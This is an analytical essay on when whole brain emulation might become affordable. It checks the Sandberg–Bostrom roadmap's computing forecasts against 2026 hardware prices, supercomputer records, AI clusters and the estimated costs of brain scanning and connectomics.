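Grace could not see why anyone would wait for the hardware's price to fall to $1,000. If a computer at that price lasts about three years and does useful work for 40 hours a week, it costs $0.16 per hour of work, and a human-level worker could earn several hundred times that. She expected someone to build the machine by the time it cost about $1 million. That assumption brings Moravec's date forward by a bit over a decade.

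Sandberg uses the same threshold, describing a million dollars as roughly the price at which an emulation starts to compete economically with human workers. Grace supplies the reasoning in a footnote: a computer that lasts three years and replaces someone who works for about $50 an hour should be worth about $1 million. This amounts to a simple formula for the most that an employer should pay:

**highest worthwhile price = hours worked × (hourly wage − hourly running cost)**

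At $50 an hour with no running costs, an emulation that works nonstop for three years, or about 26,300 hours, is worth about $1.3 million. If it works a 40-hour week, it is worth $312,000. To justify a price of $1 million, it has to work about 128 hours a week. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably get tired and need sleep, so its owner could reach such hours only by a trick such as repeatedly restarting it from a rested state.

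Halving the assumed wage halves the price, and a computer that stays useful for five years is worth two thirds more than one that lasts three. The hardware may still work after three years, but newer machines keep getting cheaper, so at some point it pays to replace it anyway.

The formula assumes that the emulation runs in real time. At half speed it would do half the work but need only about half the computing, so the amount worth paying per unit of hardware would stay about the same. The exception is jobs that involve talking to people or reacting to events, where a slow worker may be useless.

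Running costs could matter more. Each dollar per hour of running costs lowers the price worth paying for the computer by $26,300. If electricity cost $50 or more an hour, an emulation could not compete with a worker paid $50 an hour, even if the computer were free. Sandberg leaves energy costs out of his model of arrival dates, but he estimated how much energy the simulated emulations would use. Most needed far more than a biological brain, and a few needed more than the world's electricity production.

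Wages would also change, because once one emulation can do a job profitably, its owner can copy it, and the copies compete with each other as well as with people. The $50 in the formula is the wage before this competition, so it is a better estimate of what the first few emulations could each earn than of what a million could.

With no running costs, reasonable choices of hours and wages give machine prices from about $160,000 (a 40-hour week at $25 an hour) to $2.6 million (continuous work at $100 an hour). If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 to 8.5 years, the range found by Epoch AI and by Del Sozzo and colleagues, the arrival dates for the lowest and highest prices are 7 to 10 years apart. A million dollars is therefore a sensible round number, but the choice of price leaves the date uncertain by about a decade, even if we knew exactly how much computing a brain needs.

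### The first emulation may come earlier or later

The threshold marks when employers would start buying emulations. Someone who wants the first emulation for science, for prestige, or to preserve a particular person may pay much more than it could earn.

Moravec gave a numerical example of this in an exchange about his 1998 essay. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked whether the field should fire most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers if computing power really sets the pace of AI research. Moravec answered with a model in which the price of computing halves every year. An ordinary workstation, costing $100,000 a year with full support, becomes powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If ten researchers each have a $10 million-a-year supercomputer instead, the hardware is ready in year 14. But few uses would justify that price,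 so the public might have to wait several more years for it to fall. Moravec also doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries that quickly.

Sandberg's 2014 simulation has a similar gap. He counts how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one arrives. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is between one thousandth and one, because his projects spend up to a billion dollars. At one thousandth, computing has to become a thousand times cheaper before emulations compete with workers, which takes another 17 to 25 years at the growth rates above.

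The order reverses if scanning or neuroscience comes last. Hardware then keeps getting cheaper while researchers work on the missing piece, and the first emulation may cost far less than a million dollars to run. Across all of Sandberg's simulated futures, including those delayed by hardware, a million dollars would run fewer than a thousand copies in about half the cases and several billion or more in about a quarter. He is unsure how plausible the most extreme cases are. If one of them happened, the economic effects would begin almost as soon as the first emulation worked, because its owners could afford many copies from the start.

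### What a million dollars buys in 2026

The commodity estimate in the roadmap gives 2023 as the year when a million dollars would buy 10¹⁵ FLOPS. The printed supercomputer estimate gives 2019 for 10¹⁸. Both dates have passed, so we can check them.

Nvidia's B200, a datacenter chip announced in 2024, performs about 75 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). Nvidia does not publish a list price and buyers pay different amounts, but its chief executive put the price of this generation at $30,000 to $40,000. At $40,000 each, a million dollars buys 25 chips, which together provide about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS. Servers and networking could easily take half the money, leaving about 0.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

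Supercomputer prices give a similar figure. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a machine with 10¹⁸ FLOPS at $600 million, which works out to 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS per million dollars. That price includes the network, and the speed is for more demanding 64-bit arithmetic.

Consumer graphics cards are much cheaper. Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 in 2025 at $1,999, and it reaches about 105 trillion FLOPS on 32-bit numbers. At the launch price, a million dollars buys 500 cards with a combined speed of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS, though shops have often charged more. However, each card has only 32 gigabytes of memory and lacks the fast links that join datacenter chips, which is a serious drawback for an emulation whose parts constantly exchange signals.

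| Hardware and number format | FLOPS for $1 million | Compared with 10¹⁵ | Compared with 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 32-bit | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 times | 1/530 |
| B200, 16-bit | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 56 times | 1/18 |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 110 times | 1/9 |
| B200, 4-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 230 times | 1/4 |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 52 times | 1/19 |

These are the manufacturer's peak speeds for the chips alone, and real programs run slower.

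The commodity forecast has held up well. Its formula predicts 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS per million dollars for 2026, very close to the datacenter figure. Consumer cards easily passed its 2023 target.

The supercomputer forecast has not come true. Seven years after the printed date, a million dollars buys about a five-hundredth of 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. The mislabelled budget explains only part of the shortfall, because even $100 million buys only about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS in 2026, a fifth of the target. The corrected date for a million dollars, mid-2026, has also passed. Starting from the B200 figure, price-performance needs another 2.7 tenfold improvements. At 5.8 to 8.5 years each, a million dollars will buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS between about 2042, the roadmap's commodity date, and 2050.

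The B200 is 30 times faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and 120 times faster with 4-bit numbers. A million-dollar machine still doesn't reach 10¹⁸ even with 4-bit numbers, but a $100 million machine does with 16-bit ones. Chips reach these speeds only when multiplying large matrices, which is the main work of today's AI models. An emulation spends much of its time adding tiny changes to the state of each neuron, thousands of times per simulated second, and very short number formats would round many of those changes to zero. Some parts of the calculation may tolerate low precision, but nobody knows how much of a whole brain would. The 32-bit figure is therefore the safer comparison.

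The forecast that a million dollars would buy 10,000 terabytes of memory by 2019 required a price of 10 cents per gigabyte. Even at $5 per gigabyte, which would be cheap in the memory shortage of 2026, a million dollars buys only 200 terabytes, a fiftieth of the forecast. The 25 B200 chips have about 4.5 terabytes of fast memory in total.

Part of the difference comes from inflation. Sandberg and Bostrom adjusted the price data behind their commodity and memory estimates to 2007 dollars, and $1 million in 2007 is worth roughly $1.6 million in 2026. Using the larger budget raises the B200 result to about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS and the memory result to 320 terabytes, but neither conclusion changes. The supercomputer estimate, whose growth rate measures speed and not price, has no consistent adjustment for inflation.

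None of the three forecasts includes the cost of electricity or staff. The supercomputer estimate does include networking, because Roadrunner's price covered a complete machine. The commodity estimate uses the prices of separate computers and leaves out the cost of connecting them, and the memory estimate covers only memory.

Leaving out electricity greatly understates the cost of running the cheapest hardware. Five hundred RTX 5090 cards draw about 290 kilowatts at full load, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $29 an hour, or about $760,000 over three years, before cooling. The 25 B200 chips draw about 25 kilowatts and cost $2.50 an hour to power. If an emulation ran on the consumer cards and did the work of a $50-an-hour employee, electricity would cost more than half of what it earned, and its owner could not recover the million dollars in three years even if it worked nonstop.

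## The largest supercomputer available

A forecaster can also assume that an emulation project may use the fastest computer in the world, whatever it costs. The dates in the roadmap's supercomputer column are probably based on this assumption, although their label gives a figure of $1 million.

The fastest supercomputer can get faster because computing becomes cheaper or because buyers spend more on it. A forecast that extends the trend in record speeds therefore includes an assumption about future spending, usually unstated.

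### Splitting speed into price and price-performance

The speed of the top machine in a given year is the product of two factors:

**speed = price-performance × price**

If both grow exponentially, the tenfold increases they produce per year add up, so their decade times combine as reciprocals:

**1 / D(speed) = 1 / D(price-performance) + 1 / D(price)**

Roadrunner and El Capitan show how large each factor has been. Top500's *Highlights* (2008) confirms the Linpack speed that the roadmap uses for Roadrunner. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, became the fastest machine in November 2024, with a verified speed of 1.742 exaflops (1.742 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS), according to the US nuclear weapons agency (NNSA, 2024). The contract to build it was worth $600 million (Department of Energy, *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer*,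 2019).

| | Roadrunner, June 2008 | El Capitan, November 2024 | Growth | Decade time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (FLOPS) | 1.026 × 10¹⁵ | 1.742 × 10¹⁸ | 1,698-fold | 5.1 years |
| Price | $100 million | $600 million | 6-fold | 21.1 years |
| FLOPS per dollar | 10.3 million | 2.9 billion | 283-fold | 6.7 years |

On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the growth in speed came from higher spending. The rest came from cheaper computing, which improved at almost the same rate as the roadmap's commodity estimate (6.4 years) and much more slowly than its supercomputer estimate (3.7 years).

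The 6.7-year figure changes fairly little with different inputs. Los Alamos National Laboratory's 2008 fact sheet *Roadrunner* puts the cost of all phases of that project at about $120 million, which would make the decade time 6.5 years. Adjusting the two prices for inflation has a similar effect. The El Capitan contract called for more than 1.5 exaflops by late 2022. If the machine had arrived on time at that speed, the decade time would be about 6 years.

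The price factor is much less regular, because the record holder's price did not rise steadily between these two machines. According to press reports, Japan's K computer of 2011 cost about $1.25 billion, the American machine Titan of 2012 about $100 million, and Japan's Fugaku of 2020 about $1 billion. The Japanese figures include much of the cost of developing the machines. At $1.25 billion, the K computer delivered about 8.5 million FLOPS per dollar, slightly fewer than Roadrunner had three years earlier. A forecaster who used it as the endpoint would have concluded that supercomputing was not getting cheaper.

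### What the spending forecast adds

The table below starts from El Capitan and separates the two factors to show how much the date depends on rising prices. In the first column of new dates, the top machine's price keeps growing as it did between 2008 and 2024. In the others, it stays at $600 million or $100 million. Dates are rounded to the nearest year.

| Level of detail | Roadmap, supercomputer estimate | Price keeps rising | Price stays at $600 million | Price held at $100 million |
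|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, electrophysiology | 2033 | 2044 | 2050 | 2055 |
| 6, metabolome | 2044 | 2059 | 2070 | 2075 |

The 2044 date for level 5 depends on someone paying about $4.8 billion for a single computer that year, and the 2059 date for level 6 depends on someone paying about $25 billion. If governments will spend no more than $600 million, the level 5 date is 6 years later and the level 6 date is 11 years later. At $100 million, the level 5 date is 2055, which is also the date the roadmap's commodity formula gives for that budget.

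All of these dates are later than the printed ones because top machines have improved more slowly than they did before 2008. The roadmap's trend puts the fastest machine at about 103 exaflops in mid-2026. The actual record holder, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, reached 2.198 exaflops, about a forty-seventh of that. Top500 (2026) reports that LineShine kept first place in November and that the top ten machines had not changed since June. In the two years after El Capitan took the record, the top speed rose by only 26%. At the average rate since 2008, it would have grown to about two and a half times its starting level.

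The printed level 4 date has proved more accurate. The roadmap gave 2019 as the date for 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and the American machine Frontier passed that speed on the Top500 list in 2022. The list may make the delay look longer than it was, because Chinese laboratories reportedly had machines this fast in 2021 but never submitted them. James (2026), in *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*, describes LineShine as ending years of Chinese absence.

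Electricity may limit top machines before money does. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that growing numbers of processors would run into limits on energy, cooling and space. They cite a study's projection that massively parallel computers would end up between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPS with the technology then foreseeable, short of the 10²² that level 5 needs. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts (Top500, 2026). A machine of 10²² FLOPS with the same efficiency would draw about 190 gigawatts. LineShine does about 200 times as much arithmetic per watt as the average top-ten machine of 2008, and another gain of that size would cut that to about one gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

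### The roadmap's argument and the 500th machine

Sandberg and Bostrom give two reasons for using supercomputer speeds directly. First, whole brain emulation would probably be a major research project, so they thought it would very likely have one of the world's 500 fastest machines available. Neuroscientists had already used several of the top ones. Second, the project could share the cost of the computer with others.

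This is an argument for access to some machine on the list, not necessarily the first. Sandberg and Bostrom accordingly base their formula for this method on the machine in 500th place, which they say would cost on the order of $10 million:

**FLOPS = 8.996 × 10⁶ × 10^((t − 2008) / 3.92)**

They add that up to a hundred times more power would be available from machines higher up the list.

This formula almost certainly gives speed in millions of FLOPS (MFLOPS), not in FLOPS as printed. The roadmap's other two processing formulas also give MFLOPS. As printed, the formula gives the 500th-fastest supercomputer of 2008 a speed of 9 million FLOPS, far below that of an ordinary desktop computer of the time. The slowest machine on the June 2008 list ran at 9.0 trillion FLOPS, a million times faster. With the corrected unit, Roadrunner is 114 times faster than the 500th machine, which fits the remark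 about a hundredfold difference.

With the unit corrected, the calculation for level 4 runs as follows.

1. Level 4 needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² MFLOPS.
2. The shortfall in 2008 is 10¹² / (8.996 × 10⁶), or about 111,000, which is 5.05 tenfold improvements.
3. At 3.92 years each, these take 19.8 years, which gives 2027.

Level 5 needs four more tenfold improvements and arrives in 2043. Taken literally, the printed formula would give 2051 and 2066.

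The $10 million price looks too high for 2008. Getting 9 trillion FLOPS for that price works out to 0.9 MFLOPS per dollar, less than a tenth of Roadrunner's figure. By the roadmap's own commodity formula, the same computing power would cost under $3 million.

The 500th-ranked machine has fallen even further behind its forecast than the top-ranked one. Top500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the entry level in June at 2.66 petaflops, while the corrected formula gives about 470 petaflops for that date. Since 2008 the entry level has grown tenfold every 7.3 years. If that continues, a project that can rely only on the 500th machine will reach level 4 around 2045 and level 5 around 2074.

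### Forecasts from very large simulations

Neuroscientists have often run simplified brain models on the biggest computers they could get, then used the results to predict when computers would be big enough for a human-scale model. In 2007, according to a table in the roadmap, an IBM group simulated 8 million simple spiking neurons with 50 billion connections on a Blue Gene/L computer, ten times slower than real time. In 2009 the group published a simulation with about a billion neurons and 10¹³ connections, roughly 1% as many of each as in a human brain.

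The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, also planned on an exascale computer (one reaching 10¹⁸ FLOPS) for its human brain model. The first European machine on the Top500 list to reach that speed was JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, in 2025.

Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki (2019) made a more explicit forecast in *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model*. Their model treats each neuron as a single point with a voltage that leaks away. When incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The model is roughly level 4, but it doesn't include learning, and its connections are drawn at random from statistics for mouse cortex instead of copied from a particular brain.

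They ran 6.04 billion of these neurons, with 24.5 trillion connections, on 63,504 of the K computer's 82,944 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, so the simulation had more than a third as many. Simulating one second of brain activity took about 350 seconds.

The main obstacle to larger simulations was communication between nodes, since each neuron sends signals to thousands of others. Igarashi and colleagues divided the simulated cortex into square tiles, one per node. Cortical neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, so nearly half of the connections stayed within a tile, and most of the others led to an adjacent one. When the researchers increased the number of nodes from 576 to 63,504 and kept the tiles the same size, the running time barely changed. They concluded that the next generation of supercomputers would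 handle a human-scale cortex within five years, or by about 2024.

This was about right in terms of size. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had come close to human scale on large GPU clusters, using simplified biology. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. That is as many neurons as a whole human brain has, but only a tenth of the roadmap's figure for connections. The program, CerebroSim, builds its network from medical and physiological data. Nobody has the wiring diagram of a human brain, so the network is a generic one of human size and does not emulate a particular person's brain.

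Official speed is also a poor guide to what a brain model can use. In the LineShine run, the program sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it occupied. Dongarra does not say how much slower than real time it ran. By the roadmap's method, running 100 trillion connections in real time, at 10,000 operations per second each, would need 10¹⁸ FLOPS, 41 times the rate achieved.

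Linpack mostly multiplies large blocks of numbers that a processor can keep in nearby memory. A brain model does a little arithmetic on each of a huge number of connections, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data. In *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models*, Cremonesi and Schürmann (2020) compared three published models and found that the bottleneck depends on how a model represents neurons and synapses, and on how often the neurons fire. They expected such bottlenecks to severely limit the next generation of simulations. Hardware trends have made the problem worse. Igarashi and colleagues expected each node of Fugaku, the K computer's successor, to have about 20 times the computing power of a K node but only twice the network bandwidth.

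If a program can use only 1% of a machine's speed, it needs a machine 100 times faster than the formula gives. At the rate the top machine has improved since 2008, that adds about ten years. The K computer run leads to a similar correction. If its running time scaled in exact proportion to the number of connections, simulating 10¹⁵ connections in real time would need a machine with a peak of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPS, more than a hundred times the printed requirement for level 4.

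The software could be somewhat more efficient, however. The roadmap assumes that the computer updates every connection 1,000 times a second, but the neurons in the K simulation fired only about four times a second on average. A program that computes mainly when a signal arrives can skip many of those updates.

Memory limits the largest machine less than it limits machines bought on the smaller budgets. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes, which exceeds the roadmap's requirements of 8,000 for level 4 and 10,000 for level 5. Only about 1,500 terabytes of that is fast memory mounted next to the processors.

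Igarashi's later paper, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), is more cautious. It forecasts a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain around 2034, a marmoset brain around 2044 and a human brain probably later than that. The earlier forecast considered only whether a simulation of a human-sized cortex would run on the next computers. The new one also extrapolates how quickly neuroscientists can classify cells, map connections and record activity, so a faster computer would not necessarily bring its dates forward.

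### Hours on a shared machine

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team published a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, run on Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. It is much smaller than the K computer run but far more detailed. According to GeekWire, each neuron consists of hundreds of interacting compartments, close to the detail of level 5. The model leaves out learning and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and it represents sensory input only crudely.

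The largest run simulated mouse cortex on all 158,976 nodes of Fugaku, or one node for about every 57 neurons. Each second of cortical activity took up to 32 seconds to compute. At that speed, the full machine simulates just under two minutes of activity in an hour.

The researchers shared Fugaku with scientists in astronomy, weather forecasting and drug discovery. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) says that the team's computing time came through a Japanese government research programme, and lists four project numbers that appear to cover successive years from 2022 to 2025. The project got access much as Sandberg and Bostrom had predicted, but this kind of access is enough only for experiments and would not keep an emulated brain running continuously.

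Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that a macaque brain of 6 billion neurons could fit on Fugaku. His claim is about memory rather than speed. If running time grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the model would run more than 20,000 times slower than real time, so an hour on the whole machine would produce about a sixth of a second of activity.

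The mouse run also allows a rough check on the roadmap's requirement. Fugaku's Linpack speed is 442 petaflops, so running the mouse cortex in real time would take a machine of about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS. Multiplying that by the ratio of human to mouse cortical neurons gives about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPS for a human cortex. This is two and a half times the roadmap's level 5 figure for a whole brain, which is close for such rough estimates. The neuron ratio doesn't account for connections, however, and human neurons tend to have more of them than mouse neurons.

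Multiplying a supercomputer's price by a project's share of its time converts that access into an equivalent hardware budget. Suppose an emulation needs all of a $600 million computer to run in real time, and the project gets 1% of the hours. Its share is equivalent to $6 million of hardware and provides about 88 hours a year, enough for less than four days of emulated life.

For a short test, those hours are worth much more than $6 million in cash, because a machine at that price would have about a hundredth of the memory and the model might not fit on it, however slowly it ran. But an emulation that runs continuously in real time needs a machine the project can afford to occupy all the time. With $6 million instead of $600 million, the level 5 date moves from 2050 to 2063.

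The fastest machine is often reserved for work other than brain emulation. Los Alamos used the first part of Roadrunner for classified weapons calculations and planned to buy more hardware for open science. El Capitan's main purpose is to maintain the American nuclear stockpile. LineShine is more open to civilian research, but brain simulation has to compete for time with climate models, earthquake studies and searches for new drugs.

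### AI clusters outside the list

The Top500 list no longer includes most of the world's largest computers. Companies that train AI models rarely submit their clusters, and running the Linpack benchmark would take expensive chips away from paying work. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies and cloud providers have installed the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips (cited in 翁, 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*). The November 2026 list had only 27 new machines, the fewest in its history, and its organisers said that growth had moved to AI clusters.

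In 2024 xAI started up Colossus, a cluster in Memphis with 100,000 H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives the cluster a combined peak of 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. LineShine's peak in the same number format is 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. The top-machine assumption therefore gives different dates depending on whether it refers to the fastest machine on the list or the fastest one anywhere. The trend since 2008 applies only to machines on the list.

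Most of the difference in computing power between Colossus and El Capitan comes from spending. At about $30,000 per chip, the processors in Colossus cost roughly $3 billion, so they deliver 2.2 billion FLOPS per dollar. El Capitan delivers 2.9 billion, even though its figure includes the cost of the complete machine and was measured on more demanding 64-bit arithmetic. An emulation project that could use a cluster like Colossus would get more computing than El Capitan offers because the cluster costs several times as much.

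## The national megaproject

A government or a very rich private funder could spend far more on a computer than any employer would. Sandberg and Bostrom call their billion-dollar version of this case a "Manhattan project". The American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, the original Manhattan Project, cost about 22 times as much after inflation.

### A billion dollars beside real megaprojects

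The US Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion and the Apollo programme at $98 billion, both in 2008 dollars.

Large projects in biology have cost much less. The Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, or roughly $4 billion in 2008 dollars. Annual budgets from the Department of Energy add up to $3.8 billion for 1988 to 2003, but that total isn't adjusted for inflation and includes only American funding. The European Union's Human Brain Project received €607 million over ten years.

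The last two columns of the table below show how much earlier each sum would buy a given computer than $1 billion would, if all the money were spent on hardware.

| Project | Cost at the time | Cost in 2008 dollars | Years gained, commodity trend | Years gained, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Brain Project | €607 million | About $0.6 billion | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Roadmap's "Manhattan project" | | $1 billion | 0 | 0 |
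| Human Genome Project | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | About $4 billion | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Manhattan Project | $2.2 billion | $22 billion | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Apollo | $19.4 billion | $98 billion | 12.7 | 7.4 |

A budget of true Manhattan Project size, $22 billion, therefore removes another 8.5 years on the commodity trend or 5 years on the supercomputer trend, in addition to the 19.1 or 11.1 years that the roadmap subtracts for $1 billion. For level 5, the commodity date moves from 2049 to 2040. On the supercomputer trend, subtracting 11.1 years from the roadmap's printed date of 2033 gives 2022 for $1 billion, and subtracting another 5 gives 2017 for $22 billion. Correcting the mislabelled budget changes those dates to 2030 and 2025.

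A budget of $22 billion would not have been enough in 2017 or 2025. The Manhattan Project's $22 billion is roughly $34 billion in 2026 dollars. At $40,000 for a B200 chip, that buys about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, about 1/150 of what level 5 needs. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 5.8 to 8.5 years, the same budget will be enough between 2039 and 2045, a range that includes the commodity date of 2040.

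A much smaller state programme could already afford level 4. Excluding networking, a billion dollars buys 25,000 chips that provide about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, nearly twice the published requirement. Fast memory is the tighter limit. The chips hold about 4,500 terabytes and a level 4 model needs 8,000, so the project would have to spend $1.8 billion or keep part of the model in slower memory.

### The price of a wiring diagram

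A megaproject has to pay for much more than its main machine. The Saturn V rockets were Apollo's largest expense, but they took only about a third of the programme's money. An emulation project would probably have to divide its funds between the computer and the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely constraints on large emulations were computing power and funding for automated facilities to scan brains and process the images.

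The best-studied case is the mouse connectome, a map of all the neurons in a mouse brain and the connections between them. To make one, a laboratory slices the brain into ultra-thin sections and photographs them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from one section to the next. Finally, people look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two into one. This last step, called proofreading, takes the most time and money. *Scaling up connectomics* (2023), a report from the British medical charity Wellcome, estimated that proofreading a single mouse brain might take 100,000 person-years.

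The physician Max Schons led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives the charity's prices as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and the whole map could take 17 years. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, although the figures he lists give 86% to 95%.

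Newer methods may make most of that work unnecessary. One of them, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit laboratory that colour-codes each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can tell neighbouring neurons apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. A reduction of that size would cut the proofreading bill in the charity's estimate to roughly $90–260 million.

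Schons thinks these methods could produce a complete mouse map in about five years for $100 million. This forecast is based on small samples. The largest piece of mouse brain anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, and the whole brain is more than 400. A programme of the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

### From a mouse to a human

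Schons expects a first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, if researchers first succeed with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a young zebrafish. He expects a first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, possibly until the late 2090s.

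He also does not expect the first human emulation to copy a specific person. Researchers will probably have to combine data from many brains, so the result would be a generic human brain without any specific person's memories. It would not count as whole brain emulation under the roadmap's definition.

In the same essay, Schons multiplies his cost estimate for a first mouse connectome by a thousand to get about $100 billion for a first human one. Later human connectomes would cost tens of billions each, because the project would already own the microscopes.

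An estimate based on the number of microscopes needed is much lower. With today's best light-microscope method for tracing dense tissue, one microscope can image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. The fastest light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a thin plane of tissue at a time, collect data 56 times faster, but not yet at the necessary resolution. If engineers could combine that speed and resolution, imaging a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 16,000 microscope-years. At $250,000 each, the microscopes for a one-year scan would cost $4 billion. Spreading the work over four years would reduce that to $1 billion.

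| Estimate | What the money covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, 2023 | Mouse connectome, with electron microscopes and human proofreaders | $8–22 billion |
| Schons, 2026 | First mouse connectome, with mostly automatic proofreading | $100 million to a few hundred million |
| Schons, 2026 | First mouse emulation | About $1 billion |
| Microscope count | Microscopes to image one human brain | $1–4 billion |
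| Schons, 2026 | First human emulation, by the late 2040s | Tens of billions |
| Schons, 2026 | First human connectome, at current equipment prices | About $100 billion |

The budget for a complete human emulation is smaller than the $100 billion estimate for its wiring diagram alone. That estimate assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, whereas the emulation budget is for a project that finishes in the late 2040s, after two decades in which those prices could fall. Schons does not break down the emulation budget, so the amount he allows for the scan is unknown.

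The microscope count leaves out staff, chemicals and everything after imaging. Storage alone could cost more than the equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human scan would produce 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one zettabyte for a year costs $240 billion. A project would have to compress the images heavily, or process them as they arrive and discard most of them, which Payne already recommends for the mouse.

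The assumption about proofreading matters even more. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so scaling the charity's price for proofreading a mouse brain by neuron count gives $9–26 trillion. Even an 80-fold reduction would leave $110–320 billion. A human brain could therefore cost only a few billion dollars if people checked almost nothing by hand.

Scaling by volume instead of neuron count would also raise the total. The number of images depends on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so Schons's factor of a thousand may be too small.

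The long-run price trend gives little reason for confidence. The first connectome, of a millimetre-long worm, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986, and recent ones of small animals cost about $100 per neuron, an average tenfold fall every 17 years. A human connectome would cost $100 billion at about $1 per neuron, a price the trend reaches around 2058. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* instead shows the price approaching $1 by 2030, which would require the new methods to work on large brains almost immediately.

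### When the scan takes most of the money

Suppose that a project has a total budget of B dollars and spends S of them on everything except the computer. Compared with spending the whole budget on hardware, the date moves back by

**years lost = D × log₁₀( B / (B − S) )**

where D is the decade time. Spending half the budget on the scan costs only 0.3 of a decade time. Spending nine tenths of it costs a full one.

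The table applies this to level 5 and a budget of $30 billion, which is within Schons's range for a human emulation. It treats the budget as 2007 dollars, as the commodity formula does.

| Spent on scanning and research | Left for the computer | Level 5, commodity trend | Years lost, commodity trend | Years lost, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 billion | 2039 | 0 | 0 |
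| $15 billion | $15 billion | 2041 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| $27 billion | $3 billion | 2046 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| $29.7 billion | $0.3 billion | 2052 | 12.7 | 7.4 |

The last two rows differ by a 10% overrun on the scan. If the project cannot raise more money, the overrun uses up nine tenths of the computer fund and delays the hardware by another 6.4 years. Large projects often exceed their estimates by much more than 10%. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million, and the final cost was 15 times that.

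The same sensitivity helps the project when funders add money. In the $27 billion case, another $3 billion raises the total budget by only a tenth but doubles the computer fund, which brings the date forward by 1.9 years.

If a simpler model is enough, the computer may need only a small share of the budget. Schons estimates that running a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 GPUs, or $800 million at $40,000 each. This assumes about 10¹⁹ FLOPS in total, or about 5 × 10¹⁴ per chip, which a B200 reaches only in low-precision arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same total would take about 133,000 chips and cost $5.3 billion. Either amount fits within a budget of tens of billions of dollars, so whether the project was affordable would then depend on the cost of the scan.

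### Whether anyone would pay

Governments have paid for larger projects than this. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took 0.4% of US economic output in their most expensive year. The same share today would be around $120 billion in a single year, which is more than the upper Manhattan Project figure and about four times the cost of the $30 billion project.

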